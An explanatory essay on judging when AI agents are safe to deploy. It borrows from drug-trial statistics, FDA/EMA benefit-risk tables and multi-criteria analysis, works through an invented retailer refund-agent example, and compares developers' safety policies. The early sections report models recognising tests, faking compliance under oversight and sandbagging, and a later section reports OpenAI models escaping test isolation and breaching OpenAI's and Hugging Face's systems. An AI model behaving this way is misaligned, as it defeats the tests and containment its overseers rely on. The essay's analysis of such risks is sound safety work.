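Tests of AI agents can miss rare events, as drug trials do, and they lack most of the advantages of drug trials. In a typical drug trial, researchers assign patients at random to the drug or to a comparison treatment. Every pill has the same chemistry, one patient's reaction rarely affects another's, and a pill cannot recognise that it is in a trial. Even so, trials miss rare side effects. If none of 3,000 patients has a particular reaction, then by the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000.

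An agent may recognise a test and behave differently during it. Satta Chiris and Mishra cite research in which models appeared compliant under oversight while covertly keeping goals their developers did not intend. OpenAI's 2026 training guidelines call for tracking whether a model recognises a test and adjusts its behaviour, according to 卜's Chinese news report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*.

A model that recognises a test may or may not change its behaviour, and the test alone cannot show which. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) warns that AI may become better able to "detect and manipulate testing". If a model deliberately underperforms in tests, OpenAI plans either to find a test that overcomes this or to assume a cautious upper limit on what the model can do.

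The refund audits are better in this respect because they cover real requests. But if the retailer tells the agent that a clerk will check every recommendation, that instruction will change at level 3, and the agent's behaviour might change too. The retailer could test this by telling the agent that it is acting alone, while clerks still check its decisions before any refund is paid.

Updates are another weakness, because a retailer can replace the model behind its agent overnight. Under its framework, OpenAI reassesses a model if an update makes it unexpectedly more capable, or if its use changes so significantly that the earlier assessment no longer applies.

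The retailer's audits likewise cover only the version of the agent that made those recommendations, so a good record with one model is weak evidence about its replacement. The retailer should restart the count of clean audits when it changes the model, and repeat at least some audits after a significant change to the agent's instructions or tools.

The rule of three also assumes that cases are independent, and refund requests often resemble one another. Suppose requests come in groups of ten that the agent always handles in the same way, such as claims about the same faulty kettle. Then 2,000 audits count as only 200 independent cases, and the upper bound rises from 15 serious errors a week to 150. Once someone finds wording that fools the agent, others can copy it, and an error that never appeared in the audits may occur hundreds of times in a day.

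Agent tests do have some advantages over drug trials. They are cheap to repeat, and a full record of each action lets auditors see what went wrong. The retailer can run the same 2,000 past requests through an old and a new version of the agent and compare the results, whereas researchers cannot restore a patient to the original condition to try another drug. A replay would catch many faults that an update introduces, but it would not test the agent against new kinds of fraud.

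### What AI developers require of themselves

The companies that build the most capable models face a similar decision with far more at stake. Their safety policies concern disasters. OpenAI, for example, counts harm as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or if the economic damage would run to hundreds of billions of dollars. The policies differ in whether a developer must keep risk below some level or may justify the risk by pointing to benefits.

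Early policies leaned towards fixed conditions. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, compared developers' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that they set conditions for halting development and deployment if safeguards were insufficient. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy, quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), required the company to explain how it had reduced the risks from models with misaligned goals "to acceptable levels".

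Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. Under version 3.4, in force since July, it publishes regular Risk Reports that explain whether it believes the risks of its models are "justified by their corresponding benefits to the world". Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has become dangerous, or which safeguards will then be enough. Its assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, shortly before the rewrite, supports this. Anthropic (2026) concluded that the model had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but added that ruling this out took "assessments that are more subjective than we would like".

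OpenAI's framework has no comparable step in which benefits justify risks. If a model reaches a "High" level of dangerous capability, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before it deploys the model. At the "Critical" level, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, and it must halt further development until it has specified them. The framework's list of evidence for judging safeguards includes the model's capabilities and the risk from other companies' models, but not the model's benefits.

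In the 2025 wording that *All the lab's AI safety plans* quotes, Google DeepMind's framework relies on response plans, which the company's internal governance bodies review and approve when a model reaches an alert threshold. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to set criteria for acceptable risk in advance and to go ahead only if a model meets them. A framework in METR's archive (2025) follows the code's terms and adds safety margins that depend on how uncertain the risk assessment is. The retailer also adds a safety margin when it uses the upper bound of 15 errors a week instead of the zero that its auditors found.

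| Policy | Standard for going ahead | What the developer must judge |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Benefits to the world justify the risks | Which benefits count, and how much risk they justify |
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm | How much is sufficient |
| Google DeepMind (2025 wording) | Internal bodies approve a response plan | Whether the plan is good enough |
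| EU code of practice | The risk meets criteria set in advance | How much risk is acceptable |

Signing the EU code is voluntary, but the underlying duties in the AI Act are mandatory. The code's coverage is narrower for models that a company uses only internally. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets EU and Californian rules, applies to its released models. It covers internal models only in some cases where the risk comes from a model evading oversight.

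OpenAI's safeguards failed during internal use in 2026. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how its models got around the controls meant to isolate them during cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards. They then compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that nobody was monitoring the model that escaped because, according to the chief scientist, the company had underestimated its abilities. OpenAI's own framework treats any single test of a model's abilities as a lower bound. A rule that adds safeguards only when a model appears dangerous will fail if the tests underestimate the model. The retailer can avoid this mistake by basing its safeguards on what the agent can reach, such as payments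 and customer records, rather than on how capable it seems.

OpenAI then tightened its safety requirements. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August, reports that the company paused some training for two weeks. It also put its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on hold until it had more evidence that its models behave as intended. New monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* named Astra as the first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's response shows that a company can put safety requirements ahead of commercial gain, although it came after the breach.

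OpenAI has said that it will revise the framework, and it has already added to it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, argued that developers should have to complete structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company aims for full safety cases but concedes that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. Under the guidelines, a colleague must reportedly write a dissenting report that looks for flaws in each safety case. Training also pauses automatically if nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described separate safeguards for research, staff use and public release, with a review before a model moves from one to the next.

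### Marginal risk and competition

Anthropic's main reason for giving up a fixed level of risk is competition. The total risk from AI depends on what every developer does. Anthropic argues that if a careful company pauses while others continue with weak safeguards, the least careful companies set the pace of development and the one that paused can no longer do safety research at the frontier, which could leave the world less safe. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for.

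This reasoning allows arguments about marginal risk, the risk that one system adds to the risk from other available systems. Anthropic may rely on such an argument when the risk from the whole industry is high. It must then publish a comparison with its competitors, explain the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to raise awareness of the risks and encourage regulation. It has also promised to acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if the marginal risk is small.

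Some of the commitments in Anthropic's policy now depend on its competitors. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead in building a model that could automate AI research, it will delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its competitors at that level can make such an argument, Anthropic will reduce overall risk by at least as much as they do. The policy contains no equivalent promise for a close race against a competitor with weak safeguards.

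That gap is central to the critics' reply. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) considers a close race with a less careful competitor the most likely situation, and he expects Anthropic to proceed if it happens. He also objects that the policy sets no red lines and lets Anthropic judge the strength of its own argument, since a company can always convince itself if the release matters enough. In his view, such decisions usually come down to weighing risks against benefits anyway, but writing that into the policy makes it less likely that risks will ever stop a release.

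Mowshowitz was discussing version 3.0. Anthropic has since clarified that it may pause in other circumstances and would strongly consider doing so, but this does not oblige it to pause. Mowshowitz reports that Holden Karnofsky, who works on the policy at Anthropic, sees an advantage in Risk Reports that cannot block a release, because the people writing them have less reason to play down what they find. That is reasonable, but something else must then be able to block a release, and version 3.4 names no level of risk at which Anthropic must always stop.

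OpenAI also lets competition affect its safeguards, but under tighter conditions. If another developer releases a highly dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own only if this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. If two companies both followed that last condition, neither could relax its safeguards below the other's level.

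A marginal risk argument is stronger for misuse than for accidents. A criminal who cannot get help from one model may use another, so withholding the first may prevent little harm. But each system adds its own risk of accidents. The Hugging Face break-in would have done just as much damage if another company's models had been even less well contained. Suppose five developers each run an independent 2% risk of causing a disaster. Together they create a risk of nearly 10%, yet each can correctly say that if it alone stopped, the risk would still be nearly 8%.

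The argument from competition also lets commercial value influence the safety decision indirectly. Anthropic's standard refers to benefits to the world, which excludes the company's own revenue as such. But when Anthropic relies on marginal risk, it may cite its ability to contribute to safety research and policy as a benefit. That ability depends partly on staying near the frontier, which takes a great deal of money. The benefit may be real, but outsiders would find it hard to measure, and the company has an interest in rating it highly.

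Both companies accept that voluntary restraint has limits. Anthropic suggests that third parties should ultimately decide which developers must make a safety argument and whether it is adequate. OpenAI has called for developers to act collectively and for governments to intervene. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a December news summary, reported that the company wants developers to show that their safeguards work before their models exceed agreed limits. OpenAI has not yet said exactly where the first limit would be or how a developer would pass the check.

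The retailer should keep its limit of five serious errors a week, even though its business owner may similarly argue that competitors already let agents refund customers without approval. Waiting may lose the retailer some customers to competitors with faster refunds. But those competitors' mistakes affect their own customers, and the retailer's agent would add to the total. The retailer's customers would be no safer because another shop's agent makes 50 serious errors a week.

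## Put benefits and risks in one table

Once the refund agent meets the minimum safety requirements, the committee still has to judge whether its benefits justify the remaining risks. A benefit-risk assessment records that judgement, the evidence behind it and the gaps in that evidence. Drug regulators in the United States and Europe now put the core of their assessments in a table.

### Why regulators adopted a common structure

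In 2007 the Institute of Medicine, a body that advised the US government on health, recommended that the FDA develop a systematic way to compare a drug's benefits and risks. Eggers, Krishnamurti and Fischhoff describe this history in *Applied behavioral and decision sciences in support of US FDA's drug regulatory mission* (2026). The FDA began designing a framework in 2009 to explain its reasoning more clearly and consistently, and to show how its reviewers' detailed findings relate to patient care. In 2012 Congress required the agency to use a structured framework but specified that this would not change the criteria for approving a drug.

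The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses medicines for the European Union, started a similar project in 2009. According to EMA's *Regulatory and methodological standards to improve benefit-risk evaluation of medicines* (2014), the aim was to make assessments more consistent, more transparent and easier to audit.

*Advancing structured decision-making in drug regulation at the FDA and EMA* (Angelis and Phillips, 2020) describes interviews with more than 50 experts at six European regulatory agencies. The experts had substantially different ideas of "benefit" and "risk", and many confused the size of an effect with how certain it was. The EMA therefore treated good effects, bad effects, and the uncertainty about each as four separate things. The retailer's committee could easily have the same trouble. A member who calls the refund agent "low risk" might mean that it makes few errors,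 that its errors do little harm, or that nobody has found any yet.

A table also makes the committee's judgement easier to challenge, because someone who disagrees can point to an entry that is wrong or missing.

### The FDA's framework, row by row

The FDA's framework is a table with four rows and two columns. The "Evidence and Uncertainties" column is for facts and the gaps in them, and the "Conclusions and Reasons" column is for judgements about what the facts mean. For example, the fact that a drug causes serious bleeding in one patient in 50 would go in the first column, and the judgement that this risk is acceptable in a fatal disease would go in the second. Two people can then agree on the evidence and see that they differ only about what is acceptable.

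"Analysis of Condition" describes what the disease does to patients, including how long it lasts and which symptoms matter most. "Current Treatment Options" covers how well existing treatments work and which patients they fail. It includes non-drug treatments and drugs that doctors prescribe for uses the FDA has not approved. The agency fills in these rows partly by asking patients. Since 2013 it has led about 30 public meetings where patients describe their illness and the drawbacks of their treatment.

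The "Benefit" row covers the kind and size of the drug's effect, how long it lasts, and whether some patients gain much more than others. It also covers the quality of the trials, such as whether they measured something that matters to patients. The "Risk and Risk Management" row covers how severe, likely and reversible the side effects are, and whether measures such as warnings or monitoring will probably work. Risk and risk management were once separate rows, but the FDA merged them because a risk depends heavily on how well doctors can manage it.

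Reviewers then write an overall conclusion, weighing the benefits and risks in light of the disease and the other treatments. The FDA may accept more risk and more uncertainty when a disease is serious and has few treatments.

The FDA's 2020 decision on montelukast, a drug for asthma and allergic rhinitis (hay fever and similar allergies), shows why the condition being treated matters. The table sorts Eggers and colleagues' account of the decision into the framework's rows and columns.

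| Row | Evidence and uncertainties | Conclusions and reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | Asthma is serious, while allergic rhinitis is bothersome; many users are children | The two uses need separate judgements |
| Current treatments | Several for rhinitis, fewer for asthma | Patients with rhinitis have less need of this drug |
| Benefit | The drug treats both conditions | Keep it available to patients whose benefits outweigh the risks |
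| Risk and risk management | Reports of psychiatric and neurological side effects after approval; unclear whether the drug causes them | Add a boxed warning, the most prominent kind, and narrow the approved use for rhinitis |

One rule for every use of montelukast would have been too strict for asthma or too lenient for rhinitis. The FDA acted before scientists had settled whether the drug caused the side effects, because patients with rhinitis had other treatments.

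### The European effects table

The EMA's method was developed from *Smart Choices* (1999), a general guide to decision-making by John Hammond, Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa. The EMA's *Benefit-risk methodology project* (2012) adapts the guide to medicines in 12 steps, under the name PrOACT-URL.

| Part | Steps | What the assessors do |
|---|---|---|
| **Pr**oblem | 1–2 | Describe the decision, who makes it and what makes it difficult |
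| **O**bjectives | 3–4 | State the aim and choose which good and bad effects to measure |
| **A**lternatives | 5 | List the options, such as the drug, a placebo or another drug |
| **C**onsequences | 6 | Record how each option performs on each effect |
| **T**rade-offs | 7 | Judge whether the good effects outweigh the bad |
| **U**ncertainty | 8–9 | Report the doubts and judge how far they change the balance |
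| **R**isk tolerance | 10–11 | Decide how much risk is tolerable in this case, and why |
| **L**inked decisions | 12 | Check the decision against similar past ones and consider the precedent |

Assessors weigh the effects in step 7 and then ask in step 9 how much the doubts should reduce that balance, which makes it harder to note a doubt and then ignore it. Step 12 matters to the retailer too, because other departments will cite the refund agent when they want their own agents promoted.

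The effects table comes from step 6. Since 2015 the EMA has requested one for each new active substance. Each row defines an effect and gives its unit of measurement and the results for the drug and the comparator. Another column describes the strength of the evidence and any major doubts. Assessors may start with a longer list of effects, but they keep only those that could noticeably change the balance of benefits and risks.

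*A Structured Benefit-Risk Assessment Operating Model for Investigational Medicinal Products* reproduces the EMA's table for vandetanib, a thyroid cancer drug. Two of its entries for good effects, in plainer words, are:

| Effect | Unit | Placebo | Vandetanib | Uncertainties and strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate at which the cancer grows or patients die, relative to placebo | Ratio | 1 | 0.5 (95% interval 0.3 to 0.7) | Large, consistent effect, but none yet shown on overall survival, perhaps because it was too early |
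| Median time until the cancer grows or the patient dies, estimated with a statistical model | Months | 19.3 | 30.5 | Very few patients definitely lacked a mutation in the RET gene; the drug may work less well in them; a study after approval will examine this |

The drug roughly halved the rate at which patients got worse or died, but the last column includes a warning not to assume that it also helped them live longer. The column also lists the doubt about patients without the mutation, along with a study to resolve it.

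The EMA's effects table is better for comparing options because it puts their results side by side, while the FDA's table leaves more room for the reasons behind a decision. A committee judging an agent can use the FDA's rows to describe the problem and the EMA's table to compare the options.

### What evaluations of the FDA's framework found

The FDA hired a consultancy, Eastern Research Group, to evaluate the framework. The consultants examined 142 review documents from 43 drug applications and interviewed 104 FDA staff, 45 drug company representatives and 154 outsiders, including patients and doctors. The results appear in the FDA's *Benefit-Risk Assessment in Drug Regulatory Decision-Making* (2018).

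Most of the findings were favourable. Each group's average ratings for clarity and usefulness fell between "good" and "excellent", although most of the companies and outsiders thought the tables suited motivated readers who already knew something about the disease. Three-quarters of the FDA staff found the framework somewhat useful for organising their thinking or summarising their review. The other quarter thought it was mainly useful for explaining decisions to outsiders.

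The evidence on consistency is weaker. The consultants found that completed tables varied in length, coverage and presentation. In one test, an FDA expert who had not seen the original tables wrote new ones from the detailed reviews, and the two sets matched well. This suggests that the tables summarised the reviews faithfully, but nobody tested whether two teams given the same drug would reach the same conclusion.

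The evaluation also could not show that decisions had become clearer, because all 43 applications arrived after the FDA had begun using the framework, leaving no earlier group for comparison. High ratings for a table don't show that it led to better decisions about drugs. For 2021, the FDA planned a second evaluation of how reviewers across the agency applied the framework. The FDA's *Completed PDUFA VI Deliverables*, a list of public work from that period, includes no report of that evaluation, but the list omits internal work.

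Drug companies report benefits from similar methods. *Quantitative Benefit–Risk Assessment*, a survey of the industry, found that 18 of 20 companies had adopted a structured approach. Some credited it with shorter meetings and easier decisions. One interviewee said that such assessments had led the company to abandon drugs late in the final phase of trials, after most of the money had been spent. The companies were judging their own methods, but that example suggests that a structured assessment can lead a company to drop a product it wants to sell.

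The framework has not ended complaints about secrecy. After 38 expert interviews and a review of 115 articles, CSPI (2026), a US consumer advocacy group, reported that the FDA has long been criticized for revealing too little about its approval decisions. The agency publishes completed tables for the drugs it approves, but in 2018 it published nothing about applications it had not approved, and outsiders told the consultants they wanted those tables too. The retailer should keep its tables for rejected promotions, because without them nobody can check whether it treats similar agents alike.

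The FDA has also lost some of the expertise behind the framework. It had a small team that helped reviewers structure difficult decisions, including the one on montelukast. By April 2025, after a reorganisation, the team no longer existed.

### The table for the refund agent

The FDA's rows need only small changes for an AI agent. The disease row now describes the task and how it goes wrong today, and the current treatments row lists other ways of doing the work, including having staff do it.

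| FDA row | Row for an agent | Entry for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | The task and its present failures | Customers wait two days, and the retailer wrongly refuses 200 claims a week |
| Current treatments | The alternatives, including staff | Staff approve everything; the agent decides small claims; the agent decides all claims |
| Benefit | Benefits, listed by who receives them | Customers get faster answers; staff do less repetitive work |
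| Risk | Harms, listed by who bears them | Customers lose valid refunds; the retailer pays false claims |
| Risk management | Safeguards, with evidence that they work | A $100 limit, daily checks on a sample of decisions, and appeals |

Each row also needs to state its uncertainties, as in the FDA's framework. The committee could fill in the row on present failures partly by asking customers, as the FDA asks patients. Customers may care much less about a two-day wait than the retailer assumes, and much more about having to argue over a refusal.

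The committee can now compare three options. Under option A, staff continue to approve every recommendation. Under option B, the agent decides claims of up to $100 alone, auditors check a sample of its decisions every day, and staff approve larger claims. Under option C, the agent decides every claim. The case and all its figures are invented.

| Effect on customers | A: staff approve all | B: agent decides up to $100 | C: agent decides all | Main uncertainty |
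|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for an answer | 2 days | 2 minutes for 80%, 2 days for the rest | 2 minutes | How much customers value the faster answer |
| Wrongful refusals a week | 200 | 230 | 260 | Whether auditors would judge borderline claims the same way |
| Serious errors a week | 0 (assumed) | At most 2.5 | At most 15 | Staff may miss some errors; auditors have checked few large claims |

A wrongful refusal here means turning down a borderline claim that the retailer should have paid. Refusing a plainly valid claim counts as a serious error instead, so no case appears in both rows.

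The upper bounds on serious errors come from the rule of three. About 1,600 of the auditors' 2,000 clean cases were claims of up to $100. The example assumes that auditors have since checked 8,000 more of these small claims and again found no serious error. Those 9,600 clean audits give a bound of 3/9,600, or about 2.5 errors in the 8,000 small claims that arrive each week. Only about 400 of the audited claims were larger, so the bound for larger claims is 3/400, or 15 errors in the 2,000 that arrive each week. Option B therefore stays within the limit of five serious errors a week, but the audits have not shown that option C does.

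The zero for option A is correct only if staff catch every serious error, and tired clerks may miss some. Option B relies on the same assumption for the larger claims. An audit of the current process would replace this assumption with a measured figure.

Moving from A to B would give 8,000 customers a week a much faster answer but would also cause 30 more wrongful refusals. Moving from B to C would add another 30 wrongful refusals, but only 2,000 more customers would get the faster answer. The table can't show whether either change is worthwhile, because that depends on how much a wrongful refusal matters compared with a two-day wait.

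### Why the savings go on a separate sheet

The retailer should record commercial value too, but on a separate sheet. Option A saves nothing, option B saves $18,000 a week and option C saves $30,000. Under option B, the retailer would no longer spend $24,000 on approving small claims, but would spend $6,000 on the daily checks.

If the table included savings, readers would probably weigh C's $30,000 against its 260 wrongful refusals, even though the retailer gets the money and its customers are the ones refused. A precise sum also tends to look more reliable than "at most 15", even when it rests on equally rough assumptions. The committee can look at the savings sheet once it knows which options are safe enough.

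### How a table can mislead

If the business owner enters a benefit as vague as "better customer experience" under options B and C, nobody can show that it is wrong. EMA assessors avoid this problem by defining each effect precisely and giving it a scale. Even a specific benefit like "an answer in 2 minutes" can mislead, because a fast refusal doesn't help someone with a valid claim, and a fast approval helps less if the bank then takes three days to move the money. The committee should ask how much sooner customers with valid claims get paid.

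Leaving out an alternative can make a poor option look good. A business owner who wants full automation might present only A and C, and the committee would then seem to have to choose between accepting up to 15 serious errors and keeping every customer waiting. Under option B, most customers could have faster answers with far less risk. The three-option table also omits an alternative, in which the agent pays claims alone but a clerk still sees every proposed refusal. Most customers would then be paid quickly, and wrongful refusals might stay close to today's 200. The committee should ask for figures on that option before it chooses.

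Whoever chooses the rows can also leave out an inconvenient effect. A 2020 review, *Can Standardisation of the Public Assessment Report Improve Benefit-Risk Communication?*, found that the EMA's public report did not record why assessors had included some benefits and risks and excluded others. The retailer could list the effects it considered but left out, with a reason for each. Someone could then question a decision to leave out, for example, complaints from customers who cannot read the agent's English.

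Assessors can also record an uncertainty without acting on it. In *A model structure for describing uncertainties in benefit-risk assessment*, Zafiropoulos, Pignatti and colleagues (2025) found 263 uncertainties in the EMA's reports on 64 cancer drugs. Assessors described them inconsistently, and some had no clear action to address them. All 64 drugs were approved, so the study can't show how often such uncertainties lead the agency to refuse a drug. About two-thirds of the uncertainties came from choices about how to develop and test the drug, which companies could in theory have made differently.

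Zafiropoulos and colleagues propose that assessors state each uncertainty's cause, what exactly is uncertain, what kind of doubt it is, and what they will do about it. For option C, the cause is that auditors have checked only about 400 claims above $100. The rate of serious errors on those claims is uncertain, and the doubt comes from a lack of information, not conflicting results. The retailer could have staff approve the larger claims until auditors have checked about 1,200 of them without finding a serious error, which would lower the upper bound on serious errors to five a week.

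## Weigh benefits against risks with numbers

The committee still has to decide whether faster answers for 8,000 customers a week under option B are worth 30 more wrongful refusals than under option A. It can settle this by discussion, or it can put numbers on its priorities and calculate a total for each option.

Drug regulators rely mainly on discussion. The FDA weighs benefits against risks by judgement, which numerical analyses may inform but do not determine. It considers these analyses most useful when the trade-offs are complex or the uncertainty is large. They can also help a divided committee by showing how much its members would have to change their priorities to reach a different answer.

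### How multi-criteria decision analysis works

Multi-criteria decision analysis is a method for choosing between options that do well on some objectives and badly on others. The steps here follow *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), from the British civil service's Government Analysis Function.

The committee first chooses its criteria. For the refund agent, these are the wait for an answer, wrongful refusals and serious errors. It then scores each criterion from 0, the worst result worth considering, to 100, the best. For wrongful refusals, 300 a week scores 0 and 200 scores 100, so each extra refusal lowers the score by one point. For serious errors, 25 a week scores 0 and none scores 100, so each error lowers the score by four points. The score for waiting is the percentage of customers who get an answer within two minutes.

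The committee can fix these scales before it sees any options and add a fourth option later without rescoring the others. A quicker method gives 100 to the best option on the list and 0 to the worst, but then every score depends on which options are on the list.

Straight-line scales are a simplification. Customers may care a lot about waiting one day instead of two, but hardly at all about waiting two minutes instead of an hour. In the civil service guide's example of an emergency call system, going from 80 to 100 calls an hour gains 50 points, while going from 180 to 200 gains only about 10.

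Next, the committee gives each criterion a weight, based on both how important it is and how much the options differ on it. Weights based on importance alone lead to mistakes. *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024), a supplement to the British Treasury's manual on public spending, illustrates this with a family choosing a car. Safety matters enormously to the family, but if all the cars on the list are about equally safe, it should get a low weight because it cannot help them choose.

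A swing weight avoids this mistake because it measures how much it matters to move from the worst point on a scale to the best. The members imagine an option that scores 0 on everything and ask which score they would most like to raise to 100. Suppose they choose to cut serious errors from 25 a week to none, and give that swing 100 points. They then give 75 points each to answering all 10,000 customers two days sooner and to cutting wrongful refusals from 300 to 200. They divide each figure by the total of 250 to get weights of 40%, 30% and 30%.

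An option's total, *V*, is the sum of its scores (*v*), each multiplied by the weight of its criterion (*w*):

*V* = *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + *w*₃*v*₃

For option B, this is 0.3 × 80 + 0.3 × 70 + 0.4 × 90 = 81.

| Criterion | Weight | A: staff approve all | B: agent decides up to $100 | C: agent decides all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for an answer | 30% | 0 | 80 | 100 |
| Wrongful refusals | 30% | 100 | 70 | 40 |
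| Serious errors (upper bound) | 40% | 100 | 90 | 40 |
| **Total** | | **70** | **81** | **58** |

Only the differences between totals are meaningful, because the committee chose where to put zero. B scores 11 points more than A and 23 more than C, but that doesn't make it "40% better" than C.

The committee can check its weights by looking at which outcomes they treat as equal. With these weights, one wrongful refusal counts as much as 100 customers getting their answer two days sooner, and one serious error counts as much as about five wrongful refusals. Members who disagree with either comparison should say so before anyone relies on the totals.

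Adding up scores also assumes that the value of a high score on one criterion does not depend on the others. The Government Analysis Function advises analysts to listen for the phrase "it depends". For example, a committee member might say that the value of a fast answer depends on whether it is right. The committee could then redefine the first criterion as the share of customers with valid claims who get paid quickly.

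The last step is sensitivity analysis, which means changing the weights and scores to see whether the ranking holds. If the other two weights keep their ratio, B ranks first when waiting carries between about 19% and 67% of the weight. A beats B below that range, and C beats B above it. A member who would give waiting 20% and a member who would give it 60% can therefore both support B. B would still beat C, by 85 to 82, if neither option caused any serious errors.

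When public money is at stake, the British government lets officials use this method to narrow a long list of options, but requires them to compare the shortlist by cost-benefit or cost-effectiveness analysis.

### Natalizumab

The FDA approved natalizumab in 2004 to treat multiple sclerosis, a disease in which the immune system damages the brain and spinal cord. The drug came off the market in 2005 because some patients had developed progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), a brain infection that can kill or severely disable. It returned in 2006 with strict safety measures, after patients demanded it.

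*Benefit-Risk Wave 1 case study report* (Nixon, Nguyen and colleagues, 2013) tests methods of weighing benefits and risks, using the drug natalizumab as a case study. The team wrote it for PROTECT, a partnership of public bodies and drug companies that the EMA coordinated. Seven of the nine authors worked for drug companies.

One simple measure is the number needed to treat, the number of patients who must take a drug for one of them to benefit. It equals one divided by the difference in risk. Over two years, 54% of patients on a placebo had a relapse, compared with 28% of those on natalizumab. The difference is 0.26, so doctors need to treat about four patients (1/0.26) to spare one a relapse. The number needed to harm applies the same formula to side effects. About 1.5 in 1,000 patients on natalizumab developed PML, or one in 667.

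These two numbers are not directly comparable because PML is much worse than a relapse. Nixon and colleagues therefore obtained swing weights from two representatives of the European Multiple Sclerosis Platform, a patient organisation. Under the agreed weights, one case of PML counted as much as ten patients whose disability got worse. Multiplying each change in risk by its weight and adding the results gives the drug's net benefit. The table shows this calculation for 1,000 patients over two years.

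| Effect of natalizumab compared with placebo | Change per 1,000 patients | Weight | Change × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relapse | 260 fewer | 3.9 | +1,014 |
| Worse disability | 120 fewer | 5.6 | +672 |
| Reaction to the infusion | 56 more | 2.8 | −157 |
| Raised liver enzymes | 10 more | 11.2 | −112 |
| PML | 1.5 more | 55.9 | −84 |
| Return of a herpes infection | 10 more | 6.7 | −67 |
| Allergic reaction | 50 more | 1.1 | −55 |
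| **Net benefit** | | | **+1,211** |

On these figures, the benefits far outweigh the harms. PML would have to affect 12 in 1,000 patients to cancel the benefit for disability alone, and about 23 in 1,000, or 15 times the observed rate, to cancel the whole net benefit.

Nixon and colleagues also ran a full multi-criteria analysis, which again favoured the drug. PROTECT's *MCDA (Deterministic)* reports that the benefits still outweighed the risks when they doubled the rate of PML and multiplied its weight by six. They took the higher weight from the drug's withdrawal, which implied that one case of PML was as bad as about 60 patients becoming more disabled. The withdrawal may also have reflected doubt about how common PML was, since only three cases were known even in 2006.

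Two people's opinions are a weak basis for the weights, and some of the results look odd. For example, worse disability counts as only twice as bad as a reaction to an infusion or injection. The two representatives compared each of these effects only with PML, and the ratio between them was calculated from those answers. If infusion reactions count for too much, correcting this would make the drug look even better. But the weight on PML may be too low, because people find it hard to grasp very small risks and may underrate a harm they have never experienced. PROTECT later collected weights from patients in London, using four methods.

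European regulators agreed with the result of the calculation. They decided that the benefits still outweighed the risks for patients with highly active disease, even though there had been 31 confirmed cases of PML worldwide by January 2010. They also called for better warnings so that doctors would catch PML early.

The number needed to harm also helps assess the refund agent. Moving from A to B causes one more wrongful refusal for every 267 customers who get a faster answer. Moving from B to C causes one for every 67. The committee can see without agreeing on any weights that letting the agent decide large claims is a much worse trade-off for customers.

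### How much risk people will accept

The committee has assumed that a wrongful refusal is as bad as 100 two-day waits, but customers may disagree. Medical researchers measure such preferences with discrete choice experiments, in which people choose repeatedly between hypothetical treatments that differ in their benefits and risks. Researchers use the choices to estimate how much people value each benefit and how much they dislike each percentage point of risk. Dividing the first by the second gives the maximum acceptable risk, the most risk people would take for that benefit.

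*Quantifying Preferences for CAR‐T Compared to Standard of Care* (2025) measured how patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, weigh a treatment's benefits against its risks. CAR-T therapy re-engineers a patient's own immune cells to attack the cancer, and it can cause dangerous reactions. For five years without a relapse instead of three, patients would accept up to an 8% risk of dying from the treatment if it carried no risk of a reaction severe enough to put them in hospital. If it carried no risk of death, they would accept up to a 30% risk of such a reaction.

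Patients who would accept either risk alone would not necessarily accept both together. Fairchild, Reed and Gonzalez (2022) warn in *Method for Calculating the Simultaneous Maximum Acceptable Risk Threshold (SMART)* that researchers usually estimate each acceptable risk as if the others stayed fixed, although a treatment brings all its risks at once. Their method finds the combinations of risks that people would accept, and the myeloma study reported its limits as combinations of this kind.

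The 8% figure also covers only patients who were willing to trade risk for benefit. Others mainly tried to avoid dying from the treatment, and older patients without a four-year degree were more likely to do this. The Cleveland Clinic likewise reported large differences among people with multiple sclerosis, many of whom seemed unwilling to accept any risk.

Preferences can depend on what people already live with. In *Risk Acceptance in Multiple Sclerosis Patients on Natalizumab Treatment*, Tur, Tintoré and colleagues (2013) asked patients how willing they would be, from 0 to 10, to stay on a drug with a 1 in 100 yearly risk of a serious side effect. The 114 patients on natalizumab averaged 4.3, while 22 patients on milder drugs averaged 2.4. The study could not show whether risk-tolerant patients choose natalizumab or whether taking it makes patients more tolerant of risk.

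Doctors' judgments about benefits and risks are not a reliable substitute for patients' judgments, and it is hard to predict which way they will differ. Tur and colleagues cite research in which patients accepted a higher risk of PML than their doctors did. But Neurology Reviews (2012), in *Physicians, Patients Differ in Weighing Benefits Versus Side Effects of MS Therapies*, described a study in which neurologists cared more about how well a drug worked than about its side effects, while patients cared more about the side effects.

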